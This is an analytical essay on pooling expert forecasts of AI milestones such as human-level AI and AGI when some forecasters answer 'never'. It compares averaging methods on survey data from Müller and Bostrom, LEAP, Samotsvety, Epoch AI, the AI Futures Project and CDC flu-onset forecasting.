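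Müller and Bostrom reported how many people ticked "never" (two for a 10% chance of HLMI, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%) but left those answers out of their averages. Their published medians for the three probabilities are 2022, 2040 and 2075.

Counting the "never" answers moves the median further along the list of dated answers. If all 170 respondents answered and "never" goes at the end of the list, the median lies between the 85th and 86th answers. At the 50% level, 163 answers are dates, so the median is at 85.5/163, or about the 52nd percentile of the dates. At the 90% level, only 142 are dates, so the median is at about the 60th percentile.

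The published averages are enough to estimate which years those are. Suppose the dated answers, counted in years from 2013, follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. The gap between its mean and its median fixes its spread:

σ = √(2 ln(mean/median))

For a 90% chance, the mean is 170 years and the median 62, so σ is about 1.42. The 60th percentile is about 0.26 standard deviations above the middle on the logarithmic scale, which gives 62 × e^(1.42 × 0.26), or roughly 90 years. The same steps for the other two probabilities give:

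| Chance of HLMI | "Never" answers | Published median | Estimated median with "never" counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 50% | 7 | 2040 | about 2042 |
| 90% | 28 | 2075 | about 2102 |

The log-normal curve fits reasonably well. It implies standard deviations of 157 years at 50% and 434 at 90%, compared with the reported 153 and 396. But respondents like round numbers, so the real medians could easily be 2040 and 2100.

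Deleting these answers therefore changed the date most people quote from the poll only slightly, but it changed the 90% date a lot. Müller and Bostrom conclude that, in the experts' view, AI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach human ability by 2075. With the deleted answers included, that date is probably about 25 years later.

The published means, 2081 for a 50% chance and 2183 for 90%, depend far more on whether the "never" answers are dropped. Entering each "never" as 5000, the latest year respondents could choose, would raise the means to 2201 and 2647.

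The ticks also limit the group's average never-mass. If people answered consistently, never-mass is at most 10% for the 142 who gave a date for 90%, between 10% and 50% for the 21 who gave a date for 50% but not for 90%, between 50% and 90% for the five who gave one only for 10%, and above 90% for the last two. Averaging the lower limits across all respondents, and then the upper limits, puts the never-mass of the linear pool between about 4% and 18%.

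However, respondents may not have been consistent. In an earlier question about promising research methods, 17.8%, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. Unless some left the later question blank, at least 23 people said that nothing would help produce HLMI and then gave a year by which it was as likely as not. Some may have misread the box, and others may have picked a distant year because the form asked for one.

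The definition pushed at least one respondent the other way, toward "never". In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, J. Mark Bishop objected that a machine would have to master most professions simultaneously, which he couldn't seriously envisage. He wrote that this forced him to answer "never", even though machines might match people in some narrow professional domains. Deleting his answer removes a clear opinion that machines will never meet this demanding definition.

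Later summaries left out the "never" answers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists only medians and doesn't mention that some respondents answered "never". Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 report for Open Philanthropy doesn't mention it either, though it gives the dates from the 100 most cited authors, which he considered the best survey evidence available. A reader of either page would not learn that one respondent in six gave no year for 90% probability.

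Some doubters are missing from the data because they declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom worried that others felt the same, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer, and three did. Two of the three expected HLMI earlier than the median of their group, and one expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents leaned toward later dates, though they admit that the sample was very small. It also includes only people who eventually agreed to answer, and the 25 who still didn't are more likely to resemble Dreyfus.

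If just 30 of the 379 missing responses had been "never" at 50%, the median would have moved to about 2053 by the same log-normal estimate. The seven people who ticked "never" move it by only about two years.

### Putting a conditional date back together

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids dropping "never" answers by asking separately whether an event will happen and when. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP as a monthly survey whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It then asked what year that would happen, if it does.

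The strict definition required a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement before 2100, the median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

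Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives a rough unconditional curve:

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it happens before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Counting the other 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the date at which 0.8 × G(t) = 0.5, so G(t) has to be 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% dates, and a straight line between them gives

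2050 + 15 × (62.5 − 50)/(75 − 50) = 2057.5

or 2057 to 2058. The result is fairly sensitive to the 80%. With a 90% chance of arrival the median would be about 2053, and with 70% about 2063. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. If their dates are spread out like the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054 or 2055.

The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition in its text but leaves it out of the heading above, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who reads only the heading will probably think AGI is as likely as not to arrive by 2050, but on the experts' figures the chance is about 40%.

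The missing 20% is beyond-horizon mass, so it includes arrival after 2100 as well as "never". It also includes the possibility that AGI exists but most panelists won't agree that it does. One anonymous respondent to the Müller and Bostrom poll, whose comment PT-AI published, expected that kind of dispute because people would keep changing the criteria.

### Why group medians don't fit together exactly

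The 2057–58 estimate combines the median answers to two questions, and these may come from different people. An example with three invented panelists shows how much this can matter. They give arrival before 2100 a 40%, 80% and 100% chance. Their conditional medians are 2040, 2050 and 2060, not necessarily in that order, and each spreads the conditional probability evenly from 2026 onward. The group medians are 80% and 2050 regardless of which panelist gives which date, and combining them puts the unconditional median in 2056.

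Averaging the panelists' full curves gives a different answer, which depends on how each panelist's doubt that the event will ever happen pairs with their dates. The median of the linear pool is about 2052 if the most doubtful panelist has the latest dates and the most confident has the earliest, and about 2061 if those dates are swapped. The published medians are the same in both cases, so readers can't use them to tell which pool is right.

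The correct calculation multiplies each panelist's conditional curve by that panelist's probability of arrival and then pools the results, which requires the individual answers. Without them, 2057–58 is a reasonable estimate of the experts' unconditional median, but it is not precise to the year.

### What conditional dates are good for

A conditional date exists for anyone who gives the milestone some chance, including C, who has no unconditional median. It is also useful for some decisions. A government agency writing an emergency plan for the arrival of AGI will use the plan only if AGI arrives, so it needs to know how much time it would have in that case. The chance of "never" affects whether the plan is worth paying for, but not when it has to be ready.

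Asking separately also lets a forecaster put worries about war or regulation into the chance of arrival and estimates of technical progress into the date. If two groups disagree, their answers then show whether they disagree about the milestone being possible or only about how soon it will come. An unconditional median combines the two. B's unconditional median is 25 years, the same as that of a forecaster who is certain of arrival and spreads the probability evenly over 50 years.

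A conditional date quoted alone, though, doesn't show changes in the probability of arrival. If every LEAP expert cut that probability from 80% to 40% and kept the same conditional dates, the published median would still be 2050. But the chance of arrival by 2050 would have fallen from 40% to 20%, and the unconditional median would no longer exist.

The conditional median can get earlier when a forecaster becomes more doubtful that the milestone will ever arrive. Suppose C decides that if the milestone hasn't arrived by year 40 it never will, and moves the 20% probability assigned to years 40 to 80 to "never". C's conditional median falls from 40 years to 20. In the pool of all three forecasters, conditioned after averaging, the median falls from 14.7 years to 13.3. A newspaper comparing surveys from before and after the change could report that experts now expect the milestone sooner, even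 though no forecaster raised the chance of arrival by any date.

It is also unclear what a skeptic's conditional date means. Tom Ziemke, another respondent to the Müller and Bostrom poll, found it "a bit odd" that later questions made "non-believers" assume HLMI would exist, and asked whether this would make the answers hard to interpret. He was talking about questions on the consequences of HLMI, but his objection applies to dates as well. A person who gives the milestone a 2% chance has to imagine being wrong and then guess how. The milestone might come soon if the obstacles turn out to be imaginary, or take centuries if they are real but someone eventually overcomes them.

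If such a skeptic replaces C, the pooled median can depend heavily on that guess. Conditioning each forecast and then averaging probabilities gives a median of 12 years if the skeptic spreads the 2% evenly over 20 years, and 19.7 years if the skeptic spreads it over 1,000. Pooling before conditioning gives 12.8 and 13.0 years, because the skeptic's timing forecast is then weighted in proportion to the 2%.

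## The same forecasts pooled by each method

Pooling A, B and C by the main methods gives medians that run from 14 years to infinity. The table lists them from earliest to latest.

| Method | Pooled median (years) | Pooled never-mass |
|---|---|---|
| Delete C, then average probabilities | 14.3 | 10% |
| Average probabilities, then condition on arrival | 14.7 | removed |
| Condition each forecaster, then average probabilities | 17.1 | removed |
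| Geometric mean of odds, no cap | 18.8 | 0% |
| Average probabilities (linear pool) | 20.0 | 26.7% |
| Average the reciprocals of the dates | 21.4 | 0% |
| Condition each forecaster, then average dates | 23.3 | removed |
| Median pooling | 25.0 | 20% |
| Angular averaging, lines falling one point a year | 31.8 | 26.7% |
| Replace "never" with 1,000 years, then average dates | 345 | 0% |
| Average dates | none | 60% |

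The methods in the top three rows remove some or all of the doubt before averaging probabilities, so they give early dates. The geometric mean of odds keeps all three forecasts, but its date is about a year earlier than the linear pool's because it gives A's near-certainty more influence.

Further down, the order depends mainly on whether the method averages probabilities or dates. C has a third of the weight, so it can lower an average of probabilities by at most a third at any date. C's effect on an average of dates has no such limit, so conditioning each forecaster and then averaging dates still gives a later median than the linear pool.

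Angular averaging lies between averaging probabilities and averaging dates, and its median depends on the slope of the lines along which it averages. Taylor and Meng found that median pooling produces the same distribution whether the medians are taken along slanted, vertical or horizontal lines.

The reciprocal average works on dates, but it nearly matches the linear pool here because these three curves start out as straight lines. If C's line continued past its ceiling, it would reach 50% in year 100, and the reciprocal average of 10, 25 and 100 is exactly 20 years. Entering C's date as infinity instead of 100 gives 21.4 years. The two methods could differ much more with curves of other shapes.

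The never-mass column does not follow that order. Three methods give 0%, with medians of 18.8, 21.4 and 345 years. In the first two, A's certainty that the event will happen overrides the other forecasters' doubt, and in the third the analyst replaced "never" with a date. Readers can therefore infer very little from the median alone about how much probability a pool puts on "never".

### Eight forecasts from January 2023

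A, B and C disagree far more than most panels do, and C's ceiling is below 50%. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) contains a set of real forecasts small enough to pool by hand. Eight members of Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong contest records, gave probabilities for fixed years and also dates for fixed probabilities.

The milestone was an AI system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try to identify the machine and the human participants try to prove they are human. The machine had to compete with people who were in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and could consult experts. The organizers asked forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition and ignore edge cases.

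| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | N/A |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | N/A |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
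| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Published mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

(The published labels skip F2.)

These numbers are useful for comparing methods but are a poor guide to what forecasters think now. Eli Lifland, who is thanked in the 2023 post for contributing, is also one of the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026 they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their milestone is different, but the shift is much larger than any difference between pooling methods at 50%.

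### Why two forecasters have no 90% date

The two N/A entries stand for infinite dates, not skipped questions. According to the footnotes, F1 and F6 both put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%, so neither forecast ever reaches 90%. F1 cites catastrophes from which humanity would not recover, and calls the figure very uncertain. F6 cites existential risks other than misaligned AI, and thinks more advanced AI would raise those risks, for example if militaries used it in nuclear command and control.

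F6 and F7 both gave probabilities of 65% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. F7's probability reaches 90% in 2250, while F6's never does. An analyst could not have known this without the footnotes.

F1 and F6 also have the earliest 50% dates in the group, 2034 and 2035. In the running example, the forecaster who most doubts arrival also expects the latest dates. F1 and F6 also doubt arrival, but they think AGI is close, provided nothing destroys civilization first. F1's probability rises only three points between 2050 and 2100, which suggests its curve has almost reached its ceiling. Deleting both forecasters would therefore move the average 50% date from 2041 to 2044, whereas deleting C made the pooled median earlier.

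In another footnote, the group estimated that AGI would be roughly 20% more likely to arrive by 2030 if China neither blockaded nor invaded Taiwan. Such a conflict could delay AGI without ruling it out, so the risk lowers the early part of a curve but needn't lower its ceiling.

The wording of the question also mattered in an earlier round. Samotsvety (2022) reported an 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe", and a 73% chance of AGI by 2100 without that condition. The highest individual answer was 99.5% to the first question and 80% to the second. The two questions defined the milestone differently, so not all of the gap is due to catastrophe. The 81% from January 2023 allows for the possibility of catastrophe, so it should not be compared with the 81% from 2022. Yagudin and colleagues compare it with the 73%.

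### What happened to the two missing dates

The published 90% date of 2164 is the mean of the six dates that forecasters supplied:

(2120 + 2088 + 2075 + 2250 + 2200 + 2250)/6 = 2163.8

The 50% date, 2041, includes all eight forecasters, but the 90% date, 2164, leaves out the only two who said their probability would never reach 90%, so the two dates come from different groups.

Counting F1 and F6 as later than the other six forecasts gives a median of 2225, midway between the fourth date (2200) and the fifth (2250). Deleting them gives 2160, which is 65 years earlier. If two of the other six had also had ceilings below 90%, the fifth date would have been infinite, and so would the median.

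The plain mean of all eight forecasts is infinite. Substituting a year for the two missing dates makes it finite, but the mean rises by one year for every four years added to the substitute. Using 2300 gives a mean of 2198, and using 3000 gives 2373.

Samotsvety also published a 95% interval for the 90% date, 2008 to 2320, calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The lower end is 15 years before the forecasters met, and the upper end does not reflect the two who said "never".

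The post's geometric mean, 2163, is close to the ordinary mean only because it uses calendar years, which are counted from more than two thousand years ago. Counting from 2023 instead gives a geometric mean of 120 years, or 2143. EdoArad, a commenter on the post, argued for averaging the logarithms of waiting times, because a forecaster is about as likely to guess double the true wait as half of it. He also fitted a single line to the forecasts, with probability rising in proportion to the logarithm of the years since 2022, and it reaches 90% in 2148. He too left out the two N/As, and his line passes 100% in 2221, so it can't reflect those forecasters' doubt.

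Averaging probabilities avoids the infinite dates but doesn't give a firm 90% date either. F1 and F6 have ceilings of 80–90%. The other six have ceilings between 90% and 100%, with a slightly higher minimum for F4 and F5. The average ceiling is therefore between 88% and 97.5%, which leaves 2.5% to 12% for "never". The linear pool reaches 81% in 2100 and could cross 90% later, or not at all. To settle this, the forecasters would have had to give their ceilings or more dates after 2100.

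### Epoch AI's version

Epoch AI pooled the same eight forecasts for its literature review in a different way. It fitted a gamma curve to each forecaster's answers and combined the curves with the geometric mean of odds, the rule it preferred for people's overall judgments. This gave the following:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
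| Samotsvety's means | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Epoch AI's pool | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

David Atkinson, who did the calculation, called the results "pretty similar" in a comment on the post. They are similar at 50%, but at 90% Epoch AI's date is 60 years earlier than the group's, even though the group's date already excluded the two most doubtful forecasters. Six of the eight forecasters reach 90% after 2104 or never reach it.

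Epoch AI changed both the curves and the pooling rule. Samotsvety's post also gives the geometric mean of odds for the raw answers, without curves, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. For 2100, that mean is 82%, barely above the ordinary average of 81%.

One can fit gamma curves to the eight rows by least squares, counting years from 2023. Pooling these curves by the geometric mean of odds reproduces Epoch AI's 89%, and averaging their probabilities gives about 86%.

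| Chance of AGI by 2100 | Raw answers | Gamma curves |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 81% | about 86% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 82% | 89% |

Most of the gap between 81% and 89% comes from the curves, which add five to seven percentage points depending on the pooling rule. The rule itself adds at most two or three.

About half of the curves' effect comes from F1 and F6. A gamma curve has to climb to 100%, so the best fit for F1 reaches about 93% by 2100, although F1 gave 78% by then and no more than 90% ever. F6's curve reaches about 87%, compared with a stated 80%. The other half comes mainly from F3, F5, F7 and F8, who did give 90% dates but expect the probability to rise slowly towards the end. F3's forecast, for example, rises only from 87% in 2100 to 90% in 2120, and a gamma curve that fits F3's early answers can't flatten out that much. Some of the distortion would therefore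 remain even if no forecaster put any probability on "never".

The pooling rule makes little difference to the raw answers because none of them is extreme; for 2100 they run from 67% to 93%. Adamczewski gives an example in which an extreme forecast makes the two rules give very different results. With forecasts of 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. Lowering the 1% to 0.1% barely changes the average, which becomes 5.05%, but cuts the geometric mean of odds to 1.0%. Fitting gamma curves pushes several of the Samotsvety forecasts closer to 100%, which raises the geometric mean of odds more than the average. Switching rules therefore adds more in the right-hand column of the table than in the left.

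The effects of the pooling rule and the fitted curve are harder to separate for the 90% date, because the raw answers don't determine that date under either rule. Averaging the refitted gamma curves puts it around 2120, so with those curves the choice of rule accounts for roughly 15 years. If the curves didn't have to reach 100%, the date could be a century later or might not exist.

These choices affected Epoch AI's combined forecast, which gave Samotsvety a weight of 0.40, the largest of the five judgment-based sources. Replacing Samotsvety's 89% with the 82% from the raw answers would lower the combined chance of AGI by 2100 from 88% to 85%. Epoch AI warned that the fitted curves would probably misrepresent respondents' beliefs in some important ways.

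### When the treatment of "never" matters

Putting the dates side by side shows where the methods separate:

| How the eight forecasts are pooled | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, missing dates dropped | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Mean, missing dates infinite | 2026 | 2041 | infinite |
| Median, missing dates dropped | 2026 | 2038 | 2160 |
| Median, missing dates last | 2026 | 2038 | 2225 |
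| Gamma curves, geometric mean of odds | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

The dates differ by two years at 10% and five years at 50%. At 90%, the finite ones alone differ by 121 years.

Every forecaster reaches 50% by 2060 and has a ceiling of at least 80%. Up to the lowest ceiling in a group, every date is finite, so the methods have no infinite dates to drop, replace or put last. The first two rows must therefore agree with each other at 50%, as must the next two. Each pair starts to disagree somewhere between 80% and 90%, but the footnotes are too vague to show exactly where.

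Conditioning is the exception because it changes a forecaster's dates at every probability, but its effect here is small. Suppose F1 and F6 have ceilings of 85% and everyone else has a ceiling of 100%. The conditional medians for F1 and F6 are the dates at which their original curves reach 42.5%, about 2031 for both. This moves the average of the eight medians from 2041.4 to 2040.6.

The pattern is easier to see if F1 becomes more pessimistic about catastrophe while keeping the same views on timing. Start from a ceiling of 85% and shrink F1's whole curve in proportion, with straight lines between the stated points:

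| F1's ceiling | F1's 50% date | Mean 50% date of all eight | Median 50% date of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2034 | 2041 | 2038 |
| 70% | 2041 | 2042 | 2039 |
| 55% | 2088 | 2048 | 2039 |
| 49% | never | infinite | 2039 |

The first cut of 15 points delays F1's date by seven years, and the second delays it by another 47, because the date now falls on the flat part of F1's curve. This happens before any date becomes infinite, so even a survey with no "never" answers can give a pooled mean that depends heavily on one person's estimate of the ceiling. The median barely changes, because F1's date only moves from one side of the middle to the other.

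If the chosen probability is low enough for every forecaster to reach it, the treatment of "never" doesn't matter, but pooling methods can still give different dates. In the running example, all three forecasters reach 25%, in years 5, 12.5 and 50. The mean date is year 22.5, the median is year 12.5 and the linear pool reaches 25% in year 10, because A, B and C disagree about timing. The Samotsvety forecasters disagree much less, with 50% dates only 26 years apart, so the pooling method matters less. Epoch AI's judgment-based pool was less sensitive to the method than its pool of models, which Epoch AI similarly attributed to the judgment-based forecasts varying less and having thinner tails.

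The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel is in much the same position as the Samotsvety group. Its median 80% chance of AGI before 2100 was enough to estimate an unconditional 50% date, but not a 90% date.

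## Choosing a method, reporting the result and scoring it

The pooled medians for A, B and C range from 14 years to infinity, and a sensible choice among them depends on what the date will be used for.

An insurer pricing a 20-year policy needs the chance of arrival within 20 years. The linear pool gives this directly by averaging A's 100%, B's 40% and C's 10% to get 50%. The average alone doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree, since three forecasts of 50% would give the same result. Publishing the individual probabilities, or at least their range, shows the disagreement.

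An agency writing an emergency plan needs to know when the milestone will arrive if it does arrive. Pooling the forecasts before conditioning on arrival gives 14.7 years. Conditioning before pooling gives 17.1 years, which suits a panel whose doubts are political rather than technical. Neither figure includes the probability that the milestone does not arrive.

Median pooling suits a journalist who wants a typical forecaster's view. It gives 25 years here but doesn't show how strongly C doubts arrival, so the journalist should also report how many forecasters have no 50% date (one of the three in this case).

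None of these people needs the average of the forecasters' unconditional dates, or a pool that leaves out the "never" answers.

### What to publish

With a 40-year horizon, a full report on A, B and C could be this short:

> On average, the three forecasters give a 67% probability to arrival within 40 years, 6% to later arrival and 27% to "never". The median time to arrival is 20 years when "never" is counted as an outcome, and 14.7 years among cases of arrival only. One forecaster had no date by which arrival reached a 50% chance, and the averages include that forecast unchanged.

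If the survey hadn't asked about "never", the report couldn't split the 33% between "never" and "after 40 years", and any conditional median would have to assume arrival within 40 years (13.3 years). If the questions had stopped at year 15, when the pooled probability of arrival is 37.5%, the report could only give the median as "later than 15 years".

Five sentences are still too long for a headline, which is usually a single year. Ord (2026) argues in *Broad timelines* that most people read a named year as the time when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, rather than as a median. A commenter on the essay suggests giving the 25%, 50% and 75% dates instead, as American colleges do with applicants' test scores. For A, B and C, the first two would be 10 and 20 years, and the third should be printed as "none" because the pool levels off at 73%.

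Ord also breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*, into American presidential terms. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. This format represents uncertainty better because the last category has no end date and the probabilities always add up to 100%.

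### Checking the AI Futures Project's forecasts

Readers can test a published date by restoring anything the analyst excluded, comparing the highest cumulative probability of arrival in the pooled forecast with the highest in each individual forecast, and changing any number used to represent "never". The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, is a good test case because its members publish separate forecasts and explain their adjustments.

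The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out some futures, even though nobody there deleted any "never" answers. In August 2026 the organisation clarified that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none.

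One of them, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 to an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. A reader who thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible can put it back. Suppose that a slowdown, if it happens, delays the milestone past January 2035:

| Reader's chance of a slowdown | By January 2030 | By January 2035 | Median |
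|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | before 2030 |
| 25% | 45% | 60% | 2031 |
| 40% | 36% | 48% | after January 2035 |

The project's newest forecast, from November 2026, puts arrival much earlier but depends on a similar assumption. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, provided nobody substantially slows development on purpose. For a reader who gives a 25% chance to a slowdown that lasts past 2027, the range falls to 26–49%.

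The late quantiles show uncertainty that the medians don't. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), posted on 31 December, gives Eli Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder as mid-2027 for a 10% chance, mid-2032 for 50% and 2085 for 90%. The 90% date is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10% date is only five years before it. Lifland started from the output of the group's model and adjusted it for possible errors in the model and for shortages of training data. These adjustments moved the median by about a year and a half and the 90% date by 23 years. A larger shift at the 90% date is to be expected, because the cumulative probability curve is so flat there.

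Lifland's 90% date of 2085 also means that the ceiling, the probability that the event ever happens, is at least 90% in that forecast. The published dates don't show how much of the last 10% is "never", but this hardly matters for the median. Conditioning on arrival by 2085 excludes the whole 10% and moves the median only about half a year earlier, to the date when the original forecast reaches 45%.

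Ranking two forecasters by their medians can even put their doubts in the wrong order. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence in January 2026 was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035. But a commenter on Ord's essay lists a later 90% date for superintelligence for Kokotajlo (2195) than for Lifland (2165).

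Kokotajlo's late probabilities are also hard to determine. In the December post he put "say, still 6%" on there being no artificial general intelligence in 2050. Ord, apparently looking at the same forecast, puts its 90% date after 2050, which implies at least a 10% chance of no artificial general intelligence by then.

For the last check, the closest thing to a stand-in for "never" is Halstead's cap on very long delays. In some of the model's simulations, the step from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes a very long time. Halstead thought this unrealistic because the model ignores AI's effect on hardware research, so he drew a maximum delay for each simulation from four equally likely values: two years, five years, ten years and infinity. In three-quarters of the simulations, the cap therefore puts the second milestone within ten years of the first,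 whatever the model originally produced. The cap may well be reasonable, but anyone quoting the late dates for the second milestone should first check how they change with a longer cap.

Other inputs can matter as much as a cap. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from an organization that evaluates AI systems, criticizes an earlier version of the model for its sensitivity to one parameter, which controls whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049. In August the project added two other methods of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster now weights the three methods and combines their results in a linear pool.

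Readers also need to know which statistic a reported date represents. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the most likely year in its old forecast with the date its new model gives when every parameter is set to its median. The latter date may not be the median of the simulations, and when "never" is a possible outcome, the median simulation can end in "never" even though the median parameters give a date. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a 60% chance of being possible. Setting both to their median value, "possible", produces a date. But both are possible in only 36% of simulations, so the median outcome is "never".

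### Scoring the probability left at the horizon

Once the horizon passes, a scorer can treat "not yet" as one more outcome. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so zero is perfect and more negative is worse. The ranked probability score compares the cumulative curve with events at several dates tₖ, the last of which is the horizon:

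RPS = Σ (F(tₖ) − oₖ)²

Here oₖ is 1 if the milestone has arrived by tₖ and 0 if it hasn't, and lower scores are better.

Take the linear pool of A, B and C with a horizon of 40 years. It gives 50% to arrival in the first 20 years, 16.7% to the next 20 and 33.3% to "not by year 40". An analyst who deletes the last outcome and rescales the others gets 75%, 25% and zero. With the ranked score computed at years 20 and 40, the two versions compare as follows:

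| What happens | Log score, full pool | Log score, mass deleted | Ranked score, full pool | Ranked score, mass deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in years 0–20 | −0.69 | −0.29 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Arrival in years 20–40 | −1.79 | −1.39 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| No arrival by year 40 | −1.10 | −∞ | 0.69 | 1.56 |

Deletion improves the log score by 0.41 if the milestone arrives in time and makes it infinitely bad otherwise. The ranked score penalizes deletion less in the last row, but it also penalizes it in the middle row, because the rescaled forecast put too much probability on an early arrival.

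The first two rows show why a scorer has to include milestones that haven't arrived. If someone graded only the forecasts whose milestones had arrived, deletion would always improve the log score, and they would conclude that leaving out doubt makes forecasts better.

No such score can test the never-mass itself, because no finite wait can confirm that the milestone will never arrive. If it hasn't arrived by year 80, C gets the same score as the forecaster who was certain of arrival and spread the probability evenly over 200 years, because their curves are identical until then. If it arrives in year 120, C scores worse than that forecaster, but so would someone who was certain it would arrive and expected it in year 500.

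### Flu seasons that don't start

American flu forecasters have predicted a date that may not exist, the week of season onset, often enough for their accuracy to be measured. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an annual forecasting challenge since the 2013/14 season. As Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, teams forecast seven quantities, including onset week, for the whole country and for ten regions each week from early November to mid-May. Onset week is the first of at least three consecutive weeks in which the share of doctor's visits for flu-like illness is at or above a baseline.

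A mild year may have no onset, so teams divided 100% probability among the weeks of the season and one extra bin for no onset. The organizers scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted any score below −10 as −10. For seasons without an onset, they included every week's forecast in the average scores.

The floor kept a single zero from ruining a team's average score, but a zero still lowered it substantially. A team that gave 40% to the right outcome in 19 forecasts and zero in the twentieth would have an average log score of −1.37, about the same as if it had given the right outcome 25% every time.

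*Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes the CDC's pool as the arithmetic mean of all the submitted distributions, so the pooled chance of no onset was the average of the teams' chances. Reich and colleagues built a weighted pool from 21 models, with weights based on accuracy over seven past seasons. In 2017/18, an unusually severe season, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right outcome was 0.337, compared with 0.321 for the simple-average pool. The weighted pool beat all of its component models and came second of the 29 entries, behind a pool of human judgments.

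The weighted pool was also the only one of six leading models that never ranked last across 77 combinations of region and quantity. Over the earlier seasons, its forecasts had tended to be somewhat too wide, as Gneiting and Ranjan's theory predicts for averages of well-calibrated forecasts.

These results give the linear pool limited support. They average over all seven quantities, only one of which was onset, and don't show how well the pool did on the no-onset bin. The study also compared linear pools with each other and with single models, but not with averages of dates.

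The scoring also gave credit for probability on the week before or after the true one, which Reich and colleagues acknowledge could tempt teams to submit something other than their real beliefs. The challenge dropped this rule starting with the 2019/20 season, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. By 2021 it had moved to forecasting weekly hospital admissions, which always have a value. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* ranks the challenge's pool second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23.

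### From flu to AI milestones

The no-onset bin measures the probability that onset falls beyond the forecast horizon, since a region without an onset by May will have another chance in the autumn. The organizers always knew within months whether the bin was right. AI surveys can copy the bin by giving "not by 2100" its own box, averaging the probabilities and keeping the box when they score.

The weights are harder to copy because Reich and colleagues could estimate theirs from seven seasons in 11 places, whereas a particular AI milestone arrives once or not at all. They expected the same difficulty with a new pandemic, for which there might be no past forecasts, and noted that forecasters could still use a simple average.

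Forecasters do build up a record on nearer questions. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for one difficult mathematics benchmark was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, while the median for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

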